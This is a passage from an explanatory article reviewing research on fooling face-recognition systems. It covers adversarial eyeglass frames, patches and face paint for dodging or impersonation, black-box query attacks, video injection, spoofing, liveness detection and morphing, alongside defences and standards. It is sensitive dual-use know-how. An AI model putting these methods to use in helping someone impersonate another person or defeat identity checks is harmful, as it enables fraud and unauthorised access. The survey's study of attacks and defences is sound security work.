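| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Above threshold | Average probability of target |
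|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Mahmood Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
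| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The study's text gives the last probability as 0.99 instead of 0.90. The higher figure fits better because all of those photographs scored above 0.90.

Dodging worked for everyone. In five of the six sessions, the average probability the network assigned to the wearer's real identity dropped to 0.03 or less. In the sixth, which tested Sharif against the ten-person network, it dropped only to 0.35.

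Impersonation worked either most of the time or hardly at all, and it is unclear why. Resemblance does not explain it. Bauer, a 41-year-old man, passed for a woman in most photographs. Sharif, who was 24, passed for 43-year-old Carson Daly every time, but for 51-year-old Clive Owen in only about one photograph in six. The researchers supposed that some targets are particularly hard for some people to impersonate, and thought a more refined attack could do better. Six pairs of people are too few to show which pairs are hard or why.

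Sharif could dodge recognition by the ten-person network only with larger frames, which covered 10 per cent of the image instead of 6 and were easier to notice. None of his dodging photographs fooled it when he wore frames of the usual size. He was the only person in the network's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers conjectured that it had learned to associate glasses with him. Wearing any glasses, whatever their pattern, would then make the network more likely to identify him correctly. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Owen. The usual size was enough against the 143-person network.

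Some of the dodging success in 2016 may have come from wearing unusual glasses at all, rather than from the pattern printed on them. The 2016 tests couldn't separate the two, because they compared the printed frames with photographs taken without them, not with ordinary glasses. In 2018 Sharif and colleagues added glasses with no calculated attack pattern to digital photographs. A 143-person network based on the same original network gave the wrong name 26.87 per cent of the time, and a ten-person one 7.81 per cent. This effect is too small to explain dodging rates near 100 per cent. It is smaller still for impersonation, where the same glasses produced a randomly chosen target less than 1 per cent of the time.

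### What a decision threshold changes

A face-recognition network gives the most probable name even when that probability is low, unless the operator sets a decision threshold that the probability must reach. A higher threshold stops more wrong matches but also rejects more genuine users.

Sharif and colleagues used their test photographs to choose thresholds that balanced false acceptances against rejections of genuine users. For the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 eliminated false acceptances, and the system still accepted genuine users 92.31 per cent of the time. For the 143-person network they chose 0.90, which gave a true acceptance rate of 92.01 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 0.4 per cent. When they tried to eliminate false acceptances in the larger network, true acceptance fell to 41.42 per cent, and the researchers called such a system unusable.

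These false acceptance rates are for people who are not trying to fool the system. Attackers wearing the glasses passed the same thresholds much more often. Across the six impersonations, the average success rate fell from 68 per cent without a threshold to 54 per cent with one. The two weak impersonations no longer worked, and Bauer's success rate as Jovovich dropped by almost half, but the impersonations of Malkovich and Daly still succeeded every time. The average probability for Malkovich was 0.99, so the operator would have had to raise the threshold a long way to stop that attack, and the system would then have rejected many more genuine users.

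Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a success rate of one in six might be enough against an access control system that allows unlimited attempts. This is true if the system accepts the most probable name however low its probability. But with the thresholds they chose, the two impersonations that had succeeded at that rate failed in every photograph, so repeated attempts under the same conditions would probably have gained the attacker little.

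A threshold helps an attacker who is trying to dodge recognition. The study counted a dodge as successful only if the network gave someone else's name the highest probability. With a threshold, the attacker also escapes recognition if her own name ranks first but its probability is below the threshold. A surveillance operator who raises the threshold to avoid accusing the wrong people therefore makes dodging easier.

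### A commercial system and a face detector

All the results so far required full knowledge of the network. To see what an attacker without that knowledge could do, Sharif and colleagues turned to Face++, a commercial face recognition service. Customers uploaded labelled photographs, the service trained a model on them, and customers could then submit new pictures. For each picture, the service returned the three most probable names with confidence scores. It did not reveal the model or explain exactly what the scores meant. The researchers trained it on the same ten people as their own small network.

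Dodging took hardly any effort, as glasses in random colours worked immediately on several pictures. For impersonation, the researchers used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient. It tests a group of random candidates, in this case differently coloured glasses, then moves each one some way towards both its own best pattern so far and the best pattern in the whole group. The scores from Face++ showed which patterns were getting closer to the target. If the target was not among the three names, it had no score, so the researchers first directed the search towards a person who was on the list and continued from there.

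The researchers tested four pairs of people. They drew two pairs at random and chose the other two because the target was not among the first three names the service returned. They ran the attack three times on each pair, and it succeeded every time. The average number of queries ranged from 25 for the easiest pair to 134 for the hardest. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so that limit would not have stopped the attack.

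The Face++ experiment was small and easy in other ways. Face++ chose from only ten names and returned three of them for each query, which gave the search far more information than a door lock would. The researchers did not print any of these glasses, so the result applies to an attacker who can upload image files. An attacker facing a real camera would have to put a new pattern in front of it for every query.

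The researchers also attacked face detection, the stage in which most systems find the faces in a picture before trying to name them. Someone the system never detects avoids recognition without being mistaken for another person, who might then get into trouble. Detection also depends less on whom the operator has enrolled, so an attack on it might work against many systems.

The experiment used the Viola-Jones detector, which the researchers described as by far the most common at the time. It puts many small windows of a picture through a series of tests, from simple to complex. A window counts as a face only if it passes every test, so the attacker only needs to make it fail one. The tests contain yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient. Sharif and colleagues replaced these with smooth curves that behave almost the same, calculated a perturbation on the smooth version, and tried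 it on the real detector.

They hid 19 of 20 faces by changing pixels on the face. The changes were visible, averaging 16.06 per pixel when added up over the three colour channels. The researchers then added accessories to the pictures, among them a blond wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses, before calculating the pixel changes. This hid all 20 faces with an average change of only 3.01. The method probably would not work in person. Someone could wear the accessories, but the attack also needed small changes all over the face, and these were far below the printing error of 22.9 that the researchers had used to dismiss invisible perturbations. They left physical tests to future work.

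### How far the results reach

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that they tested the glasses only at a fixed distance and in steady indoor light, conditions they considered realistic for some uses, such as access control inside a building. They did not test the glasses on a street, where an attacker controls neither distance nor lighting.

The small number of people is a more serious limit. The three wearers had all designed the attack and wanted it to work, and the two networks were trained to recognise only ten and 143 people. The photographs within a session are not independent tests either, because they show the same person in the same glasses on one occasion. "100 per cent" in the table means only that one pair of glasses worked throughout one session, and other pairs made the same way might not work.

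The 2018 follow-up gives some idea of how much the results depended on the setting. The same three people tested eyeglass frames made with the 2016 method against four networks, this time moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. On average, dodging succeeded in 67 per cent of video frames, down from 96 per cent in the table above, and impersonation fell from 68 to 31 per cent. Informal tests suggested that the method did poorly under changing light.

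The tests differed in more than head movement. Two of the four networks had a different design, and the researchers had trained all four on extra pictures with glasses added, to make them harder to fool. For impersonation, they reused targets for which their newer frames had worked. Results also varied widely between the three wearers, so the averages depend heavily on who volunteered. Sharif never dodged three of the networks and dodged the fourth in 36 per cent of video frames, while the other two wearers still dodged in 95 per cent on average. None of his four impersonations worked in a single frame. He had been the hardest case in 2016 as well. The earlier conjecture was that the network associated glasses with him, but that may not be the whole explanation, since everyone in the new training sets appeared with glasses.

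The researchers also claimed that the glasses were inconspicuous, but they had not asked anyone outside the team. They acknowledged that only tests with human subjects could settle this. For the follow-up, they asked 301 people in the United States to look at pictures of frames and judge whether each design was real or made by an algorithm. Participants marked patterns from real glasses as real 61 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for patterns that the 2016 method produced for printing.

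So people can often spot artificial designs, at least when they are asked to look for them. The participants saw flat pictures, not a person wearing printed paper on her glasses, so the figures do not show how often a guard would become suspicious. Where staff are present, they can also have people take off their glasses. SC Magazine's *Facial recognition fooling glasses could subvert TSA security* reports that the researchers recommended this, along with removing jewellery, when they presented their later findings to the US Transportation Security Administration.

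## Attacks on face recognition since the eyeglass frames

The networks that misidentified Sharif and colleagues in 2016 had to pick one name from a fixed list. A door lock or a phone has to handle people who were never in its training set, so current systems compare embeddings and accept a match only if the similarity is above a threshold. The eyeglass attack should also work on these systems in principle, because an embedding has a gradient just as a list of probabilities does. How well it works in practice depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model, and also on whether researchers tested an edited picture or a person in front of a camera.

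### From a list of names to a similarity score

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs. A fixed-list (closed-set) system can only recognise people it was trained on. An open-set system, like the office lock described earlier, lets the operator enrol new people without retraining the network. It checks a claimed identity with a single comparison, and identifies an unknown face by comparing the new embedding with every stored one and taking the closest.

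A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, also list among the usual ways to score an attack:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain a hundred numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose a lock stores (1, 0, 0) for Anna and (0, 1, 0) for Ben, and its threshold is 0.5. Every embedding below has length 1, so the similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

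| Photograph of Anna | Embedding | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0 | Anna |
| First printed pair | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.48 | No match |
| Second printed pair | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.64 | Ben |

With the first pair, Anna avoids recognition but doesn't impersonate anyone, although a system that always chose the closest match would have identified her as Ben. She needs the second pair to open the door as Ben, because the similarity score for Ben must be higher than both 0.5 and the score for Anna.

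The attacker's two problems therefore become:

dodging: minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_own))

impersonation: maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target))

Here f(x) is the embedding of the photograph x, and x_own and x_target are the enrolled photographs of the attacker and her target. The rest of the 2016 calculation can stay the same.

### Frames designed by a neural network

In a 2019 journal follow-up, Sharif and colleagues kept the fixed lists but aimed for frames that people would take for real ones. Nobody has a formula for "looks like real glasses", so they used examples. They collected 26,520 pictures with an image search, kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures to a single frame shape.

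They then trained a generator, a neural network that turns 25 random numbers into a picture of a frame. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell real designs from generated ones, and the generator learned to mislead it. This contest is a standard way to produce realistic images. The researchers added the face recognition network as a third party, with its parameters fixed, and updated the generator with a weighted average of two gradients:

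update = κ · (gradient for realism) + (1 − κ) · (gradient for fooling face recognition)

They scaled both gradients to the same length and set κ to 0.25, so fooling the recogniser counted three times as much as realism.

In the video tests against four networks, the new glasses let the three wearers dodge recognition 97 per cent of the time on average, up from 67 per cent with the old method. Successful impersonation rose from 31 to 70 per cent. That second figure overstates the attack's success, because when an impersonation failed, the researchers drew another target at random, and they went through 22 targets to obtain twelve results. Even in those twelve, an average of only about 37 per cent of video frames gave the target a probability above the network's threshold, and in four of them no frame did.

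The new method also worked in changing light. The researchers modelled how brightness alters the printed colours, then varied the lighting from dim, as in a corridor, to bright, as in a shop. Dodging worked in 96 per cent of frames and impersonation in 61 per cent. Without the lighting model, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88 to 40 per cent.

A generator can also produce frames for people whose photographs it has never processed. Sharif and colleagues trained a set of generators on 100 people and picked ten pairs of glasses from the output. For 92 per cent of the remaining people on one network and 94 per cent on another, at least one of the ten pairs let them dodge recognition. The experiment used only image files. The researchers chose the ten pairs by how well they worked on the test pictures, which an attacker could not do in advance, and a wearer would have to find out which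 pair worked for her.

In the survey of 301 people, participants judged 47 per cent of the generated eyeglass designs to be real, compared with 61 per cent of genuine ones. Designs for harder tasks looked less realistic, with participants judging 45 per cent of frames for printing and 38 per cent of frames meant for many wearers to be real.

All of these attacks assumed white-box knowledge. To test them without it, the researchers gave photographs that had fooled one network to another of a different design. Between 44 and 52 per cent of the dodges also worked in one direction, and between 20 and 28 per cent in the other.

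### How much the attacker has to know

Tong and colleagues tested how an attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. They took five publicly available face recognition models and trained a fixed-list version of each on 100 people. They then calculated dodging attacks for attackers who knew the training set, the network's design, both, or neither. Attackers who didn't know the design used a combination of the other four models as a substitute. The table gives the attack success rate for eyeglass frames.

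| Fixed-list system | Knows neither | Knows training set | Knows design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the design helped attackers far more than knowing the training photographs, which hardly helped. The near-perfect rates in the last column match the digital results of 2016, but little can be inferred from them about how well an attacker would do who has to guess the design. Many developers build on published designs, however, so an attacker may guess correctly.

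The team also designed a face mask patterned with a coarse grid of colours that could be printed on cloth. Against the fixed-list systems, it worked for 26 to 30 per cent of pictures when the attacker knew nothing about the model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, one mask pattern shared by 20 people worked for 56 to 91 per cent of them, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 62 per cent for one shared eyeglass pattern.

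Attackers with no knowledge of the target system did much better with the glasses when it compared embeddings than when it chose from a fixed list of names. Their success rate rose from 23 to 79 per cent against VGGFace and from 13 to 54 per cent against FaceNet. Tong and colleagues concluded that embedding-based systems are more vulnerable. Part of the difference probably comes from how the tests defined success. To fool a fixed-list system, an attacker has to make another name score higher than her own, whereas in the embedding tests she only had to bring her similarity to her stored photo below a threshold. The researchers had set that threshold strictly, to accept one stranger in a thousand. But faint changes spread over the whole picture succeeded less often against the embedding versions of both models. VGGFace and FaceNet are also older than ArcFace, which resisted best in the fixed-list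 tests.

In these experiments, the researchers pasted the patterns into photographs rather than having people wear them, and they describe the results as a worst case for the system.

### Tests on people since 2025

Researchers have since tried many other things worn on or near the face. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe stickers on hats, patterned medical bandages, adversarial eye shadow, and 3D-printed textures that fit over the face. Other researchers projected patterns of visible light onto the skin or aimed an infrared laser at the camera's sensor. In three recent experiments, researchers photographed or filmed people using such attacks.

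*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, September 2025) presented a grey patch worn on the forehead. The method needs no gradient. It starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random soft-edged blobs, and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity score returned by an ArcFace model. It repeats this for ten to twenty thousand queries. The researchers then filmed ten people for a minute at a time as they walked towards the camera, indoors and outdoors, and compared the video frames with two large collections of faces, with the participants' photographs added. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63 to 72 per cent of frames. FaceNet, which the search had never queried, did so in 92 to 99 per cent.

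The calculated pattern may explain less of the FaceNet result than it seems to. In tests on image files, pasting a piece of another person's forehead onto the picture defeated FaceNet in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for the patch. Against ArcFace, the pasted forehead worked in 6 per cent of cases and the patch in 81 per cent, so the pattern clearly mattered there. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no such control for the videos. They also concede that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

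How often an attack must succeed depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to open a lock by impersonation may need only a moment's success, but someone hiding from a surveillance system has to succeed nearly all the time. ArcFace still identified the patch wearers correctly in roughly a third of frames, which would give an operator many chances to find them over a minute of video.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) used face paint. Its algorithm adjusts the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons to reduce the similarity between pictures of the same person, searching for one pattern that works on every face. The researchers painted 20 people, took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and tested ten openly available models on them.

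Without paint, the models matched two pictures of the same person 99.5 per cent of the time on average. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9 per cent and the best calculated pattern to 80.2 per cent. One version of FaceNet fell to 48.7 per cent, while five of the ten models stayed above 90 per cent. The light was good and the researchers took all of a person's photographs on the same day, which made recognition easier than it would be on a street.

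Before painting anyone, the team used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs, where the same pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2 per cent. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated their effect. This is a reason to treat success rates from edited files, including those in *FACESEC*, as upper limits.

The third experiment, also from March 2026, is the only one of the three that measured success against a commercial camera. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the patch on a phone that the person held close to their face, which avoided the printing errors that Sharif and colleagues had problems with. The researchers could not obtain gradients from the camera, so they calculated each patch on three open models and relied on it transferring to the camera.

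For each method, five volunteers each tried five personal patches five times, giving 125 trials. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56 per cent of trials with a smoothed version of the patch and 48 per cent with an unsmoothed one, although the researchers had expected smoothing to be unnecessary on a screen. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same kind of screen, reached 24 to 28 per cent. The researchers report, without giving figures, that a plain or randomly patterned screen did not disrupt recognition. The test shows that the attack can transfer to a commercial product, but it covered only five people and one unnamed camera, and the rate could be very different for other people or another product.

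### Two reasons to dodge

Security researchers usually treat dodging as an attack on legitimate identification. Tong and colleagues give the example of a terrorist trying to get past a biometric security check. On this view, the public benefits when the system can find a suspect or a missing person, and every successful dodge is a failure that engineers should fix.

Privacy researchers treat these attacks as protection for people who may never have agreed to be identified. *Adversarial Camouflage* proposes its paint for people at lawful protests and parades, where strangers take the photographs and nobody can edit them before a recognition system processes them. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that if a physical method keeps the camera from recording an identifiable face, the person does not have to trust whoever stores the image. They also set a stricter standard for success, which is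 that a protected face should match nobody, since a match with the wrong person moves the harm to someone else. Most of the dodges that Sharif and colleagues counted in 2016 would fail this standard because the network identified the wearer as someone else. An embedding-based system makes it possible to meet the standard, because a face can fall below the match threshold for everyone.

The technique and the possibility of misuse are the same in both cases. *Adversarial Camouflage* responds that a criminal could hide more easily by covering her face, and that the paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive rather than to provide complete anonymity. That is a reasonable answer about criminals, but it also weakens the case for the paint wherever protesters may legally wear a mask. The results support only the modest aim of making surveillance more expensive, since half of the models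 still recognised painted people more than nine times out of ten. A striped face also attracts attention from people.

### What researchers have shown against commercial systems

In a survey of 40 papers from 2016 to 2024, Wang and colleagues distinguish laboratory studies from tests of a complete product with its own camera. In laboratory studies, researchers photograph a person and submit the picture to a model or an online service. The commercial services they used include Face++, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The complete products tested include several phones and a payment app. Complete products are harder to attack because the attacker controls neither the camera nor the processing that follows.

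The evidence on online services is uneven. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues impersonated chosen people on Face++, using edited files and a list of ten names. Leonenkova and colleagues tested their phone patches on Face++ but measured only similarity, which fell to 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for earlier attacks. Without a threshold, readers cannot tell whether the service would have rejected any of the pictures.

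The phone-screen experiment measured how often dodging worked against complete products. Several participants in *Adversarial Camouflage* also reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. The study suggests that phone makers set strict thresholds, which would make dodging easier, but it did not count the failures or check whether random paint had the same effect. The strongest claim comes from Wei and colleagues, who report that 3D-printed textures evaded four commercial services designed to detect false faces, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. Their survey gives no success rates or numbers of participants for those tests, and they call for shared test procedures to replace demonstrations on single devices.

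None of the three experiments from 2025 and 2026 attempted impersonation. The commercial camera failed to recognise volunteers who were authorised users, which would have kept them out at a locked door. The experiments did not test whether a stranger could get in as one of them, which depends partly on how the product checks that a face is real.

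## Deceiving the camera or replacing its data

A visitor can open the office lock by holding up a photograph of Anna, without computing a gradient or knowing anything about the model. The lock computes an embedding of the photograph, finds that it matches Anna's, and opens. The model is right that the image shows Anna, but the lock wrongly treats this as proof that she is at the door. Security researchers call this spoofing. In the attacks on face recognition described so far, by contrast, the camera records a real scene and the model misreads it.

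### On either side of the sensor

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a genuine sensor a false object, such as a printed photograph, a tablet playing a recorded video, or a silicone mask. The sensor works normally and records what is in front of it.

In a data injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data, for example with a recorded or synthetic video. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, places this attack between the component that captures the face and the one that processes the signal. An attacker has little opportunity to do this to an office lock if the camera and its wiring are inside the wall, but a bank that opens accounts remotely has to trust a phone or computer that the applicant controls. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, note that such a device cannot easily distinguish its physical camera from software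 that imitates one.

A check for screens and masks looks for traces of a false object, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the flatness of a screen. It can miss an injected video because a recording of a real person's face contains no such traces. The check may be correct that the video shows no false object and still not detect that the video came from a source other than the device's camera.

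Better detection of screens may push attackers towards injection. Carta, who edits the European and international standards on the subject, argued this in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Injection also scales better, because an attacker who has found a way to insert false data can repeat the attack many times, whereas someone has to hold up each photograph or put on each mask.

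Injection could also make invisible perturbations practical. Sharif and colleagues gave up on them because printing would have obscured them, but an attacker who can insert data behind the camera does not need to print anything.

### How a liveness check works

Liveness detection, called presentation attack detection in the standards, tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. It can use texture, depth, motion or the person's response to a challenge, and many products combine several of these.

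Texture is the fine pattern of a surface. Skin scatters light differently from paper or glass, printers leave small dots, and a screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's grid and produce faint bands. Developers train a classifier on pictures of real and fake faces to learn these differences. The classifier may fail on a material missing from its training set, and dark or blurred pictures may not show the differences.

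A system can distinguish a head from a flat picture of one by checking for depth. Suppose a person's ears are 50 cm from the camera and the tip of the nose is 38 cm away. When the camera moves sideways, each point shifts in the picture by an amount inversely proportional to its distance, so the nose shifts 50/38, or about 1.3 times, as far as the ears. On a flat photograph facing the camera, both shift equally. Some devices measure depth directly with infrared light. A depth check can catch photographs and screens but may miss a mask, which also has depth.

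A motion check looks for blinking and the small movements of a living face. It can expose a photograph or a rigid mask, but a replayed video contains the same movements as the original.

A challenge requires a response that the attacker could not have already recorded. The system may tell the user to turn her head, or it may flash coloured light and check that her face reflects it. If it requests three actions in a row, each drawn at random from eight, there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so an old recording has a 1 in 512 chance of matching. Challenges protect much less well against an attacker who can generate a synthetic face that responds immediately.

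Detectors that use challenges are called active. Passive detectors only analyse an existing picture or video, which is sometimes the only option. Ngan and colleagues give the example of a passport photograph taken in a shop with an ordinary camera. The passport office receives the file later, so it can't ask the person in the photograph to blink.

### Two kinds of error

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these detectors:

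attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

Suppose 1,000 genuine users and 100 attackers try to pass a liveness check. It rejects 30 of the genuine users and accepts 5 of the attackers, so its BPCER is 3 per cent and its APCER is 5 per cent. If the operator changes the decision threshold to make the check stricter, it might accept only 1 attacker but reject 120 genuine users, for an APCER of 1 per cent and a BPCER of 12 per cent. Ngan and colleagues suggest that a bank may prefer the second setting because fraud is expensive, while the operator of an automatic border gate may prefer fewer false alarms.

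An average over all attacks can hide a serious weakness. If 90 of the 100 attackers used photographs and 10 used masks, and all five successes came from masks, the APCER for masks is 50 per cent. The NIST evaluation therefore reports each type of attack separately.

An alarm is less useful when attacks are rare, because a larger share of alarms are false. At the first setting, the check raises 125 alarms, of which 30 are false. If the same 100 attackers were hidden among 100,000 genuine users, the same error rates would produce 95 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones, so about 97 per cent of the people stopped would be innocent.

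### What independent tests have found

In early 2023 NIST invited developers to submit passive software detectors, and 45 of them sent in 82 algorithms. Ngan and colleagues tested these on about 21,000 pictures of genuine users and 20,000 pictures of attacks, none of which the developers could see. There were nine types of attack, and NIST disclosed only the three that several developers could detect well.

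The table gives the best results on still pictures for attacks meant to impersonate someone. The best algorithm varies between rows and sometimes between columns, so no single product achieved all these figures.

| Type of attack | Pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are rejected | Genuine pictures rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
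| Printed or displayed photograph | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The zero for silicone masks is weaker evidence than the zero for photographs, because a detector that missed 1 per cent of all such masks would still have about a one in eight chance of catching all of 207 independent examples. The third row suggests that detectors rely partly on the edges of a photograph or the hands holding it, since every algorithm's error rate rose when these were out of view, in some cases considerably.

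NIST also tested 27 of the algorithms on evasion, where the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, and found it harder to detect. When the detectors were allowed to reject 1 per cent of genuine pictures, the best one missed 62 per cent of type 4 attacks and 5 per cent of silicone masks. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation and most types of evasion. Many algorithms also did better on video than on a single picture.

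All nine types were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST did not test active checks, special sensors or injection.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since run a test that did include active systems. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, a trade article from Biometric Update, reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the test's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one met the limit for missed attacks. That system, supplied by Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Paravision said that passive detection was no longer the weaker option. The result supports this for Paravision's own product, but not for the other 11 passive systems.

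Of the six active systems, two met the limit for genuine users and three met the limit for attacks. One missed no attacks but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, just over the 5 per cent limit. Another met every limit, rejecting 4.8 per cent of genuine users and missing 3.3 per cent of attacks, but each check took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for the successful passive system.

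These results cast some doubt on the view of Chris Allgrove, the chief technology officer of a testing laboratory, who called presentation attack detection "fairly mature at this point and effective these days", according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. That may be true of the best products, but it is probably not true of most of the 12 passive systems.

Lighting affects genuine users too. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users, and the researchers checked whether each product's rejection rate stayed below 3 per cent on all three phones.

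Seven of the nine did so in office light with staff helping the volunteers. Only four did so when the volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, and only one did so in near darkness. One detector that had rejected nobody in office light rejected 66 per cent of volunteers in low light on one phone. Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical detector's rejection rate would rise from 1.4 per cent in office light to 2.8 per cent with the app and 5.4 per cent in low light. The app may not explain all of the first increase, because the light in that test was also warmer and came more from the front. The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether bad light also helps attackers.

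### Protecting the path from the sensor to the model

Since an injected video may show a real face, defences against injection also need to examine where the data came from. The most direct way is capture attestation, in which the camera signs its data with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(picture, random number))

The server sends the camera a new random number. The camera combines this number with the picture and calculates a short digest that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It signs the digest with its private key and sends the picture and signature to the server, which recalculates the digest and verifies the signature with the matching public key. This check rejects a video from another source because it has no valid signature, and an old recording because its digest was calculated with an old number.

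A valid signature proves which camera took the picture, but not what was in front of the lens. Somebody can still hold up a photograph to a camera that signs its data, so attestation has to be used alongside liveness detection. Verification also fails if an app does ordinary processing, such as cropping or compressing the picture, after the camera has signed it, because the digest no longer matches.

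Few systems can rely on cameras that sign their footage yet, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics think signing in the camera's own firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

A device integrity check provides weaker assurance but works with existing hardware. The phone sends evidence about its hardware and software, ideally from a protected chip, and the server checks it for signs that someone has tampered with the device or is imitating it. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, notes that an app installed on a phone can usually check more about the device than a web page can. He works for a company that sells identity checks, but his point follows from the limits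 browsers place on web pages. Strict checks can shut out honest people with old or unusual devices.

A third defence looks for signs that a computer generated the video, such as lighting that does not fit the face or details that change between frames. As with texture checks, a classifier may not recognise a method that was missing from its training data. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) tried to fill such gaps with a dataset that simulates 14 physical and 40 digital kinds of attack on each of 2,875 people. Even a perfect detector of synthetic video would accept an injected, unaltered recording of a real person. The system needs a challenge or evidence about the device to catch that.

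### Standards for injection tests

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published the first official method for testing these defences. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) covers injection attempts and tests with genuine users. It leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC 30107 series, so a product can pass one kind of test and still be open to the other kind of attack. It also does not evaluate how manufacturers implement cryptographic mechanisms, so a certificate does not establish that a camera keeps its signing key safe.

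ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European text, is still in development. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year. In February 2026, Allgrove expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature.

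Laboratories are testing products against the European specification. By autumn 2026, the French laboratory CLR Labs had certified products from three companies at its high level, and BixeLab had tested products from three more, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*. The tests are independent, but the public hears of them mainly from the companies that passed. Companies that fail have little reason to announce it, so the published results cannot show how well a typical product resists injection. They also lack the side-by-side comparison that NIST and the Department of Homeland Security provided for liveness detection.

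Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* quotes a proposal's claim that "there is no shared way of talking about injection attacks" or their detection. Two Biometric Update articles also give different forecasts from the same 2026 market report, one of more than 300 million injection attacks in 2028 and the other of more than 4 billion by that year. The figures may count different things, but neither article explains the gap.

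### A blended face at enrolment

An attacker can also put false data into the record that the system compares later pictures against. In face morphing, the attacker blends photographs of two people into one and gets it accepted as the official photograph on one person's identity document. Both people may then pass as the document's holder.

The toy embeddings from the office lock show why. Anna's stored embedding was (1, 0, 0), Ben's was (0, 1, 0), and the threshold was 0.5. If a morph of their faces has the embedding (0.71, 0.71, 0), its similarity to each of theirs is 0.71, so the lock would accept either person if an administrator enrolled the morph. A liveness check at the door would not help, because the person standing there is alive and is not wearing or holding anything false.

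Detection software can look for traces of blending in the submitted photograph, or compare it with a new one taken under supervision. NIST tests such software continuously, and its *FATE MORPH*, whose summary table dates from January 2026, reports the share of morphs that each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of genuine photographs. At that rate, an office that received 100,000 genuine photographs would have to examine 300 false alarms. NIST sets the rate this low because nearly all applicants are honest. Taking the photograph at the office removes most of the opportunity to submit a morph, since the applicant never supplies a file.

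### False signals to other sensors

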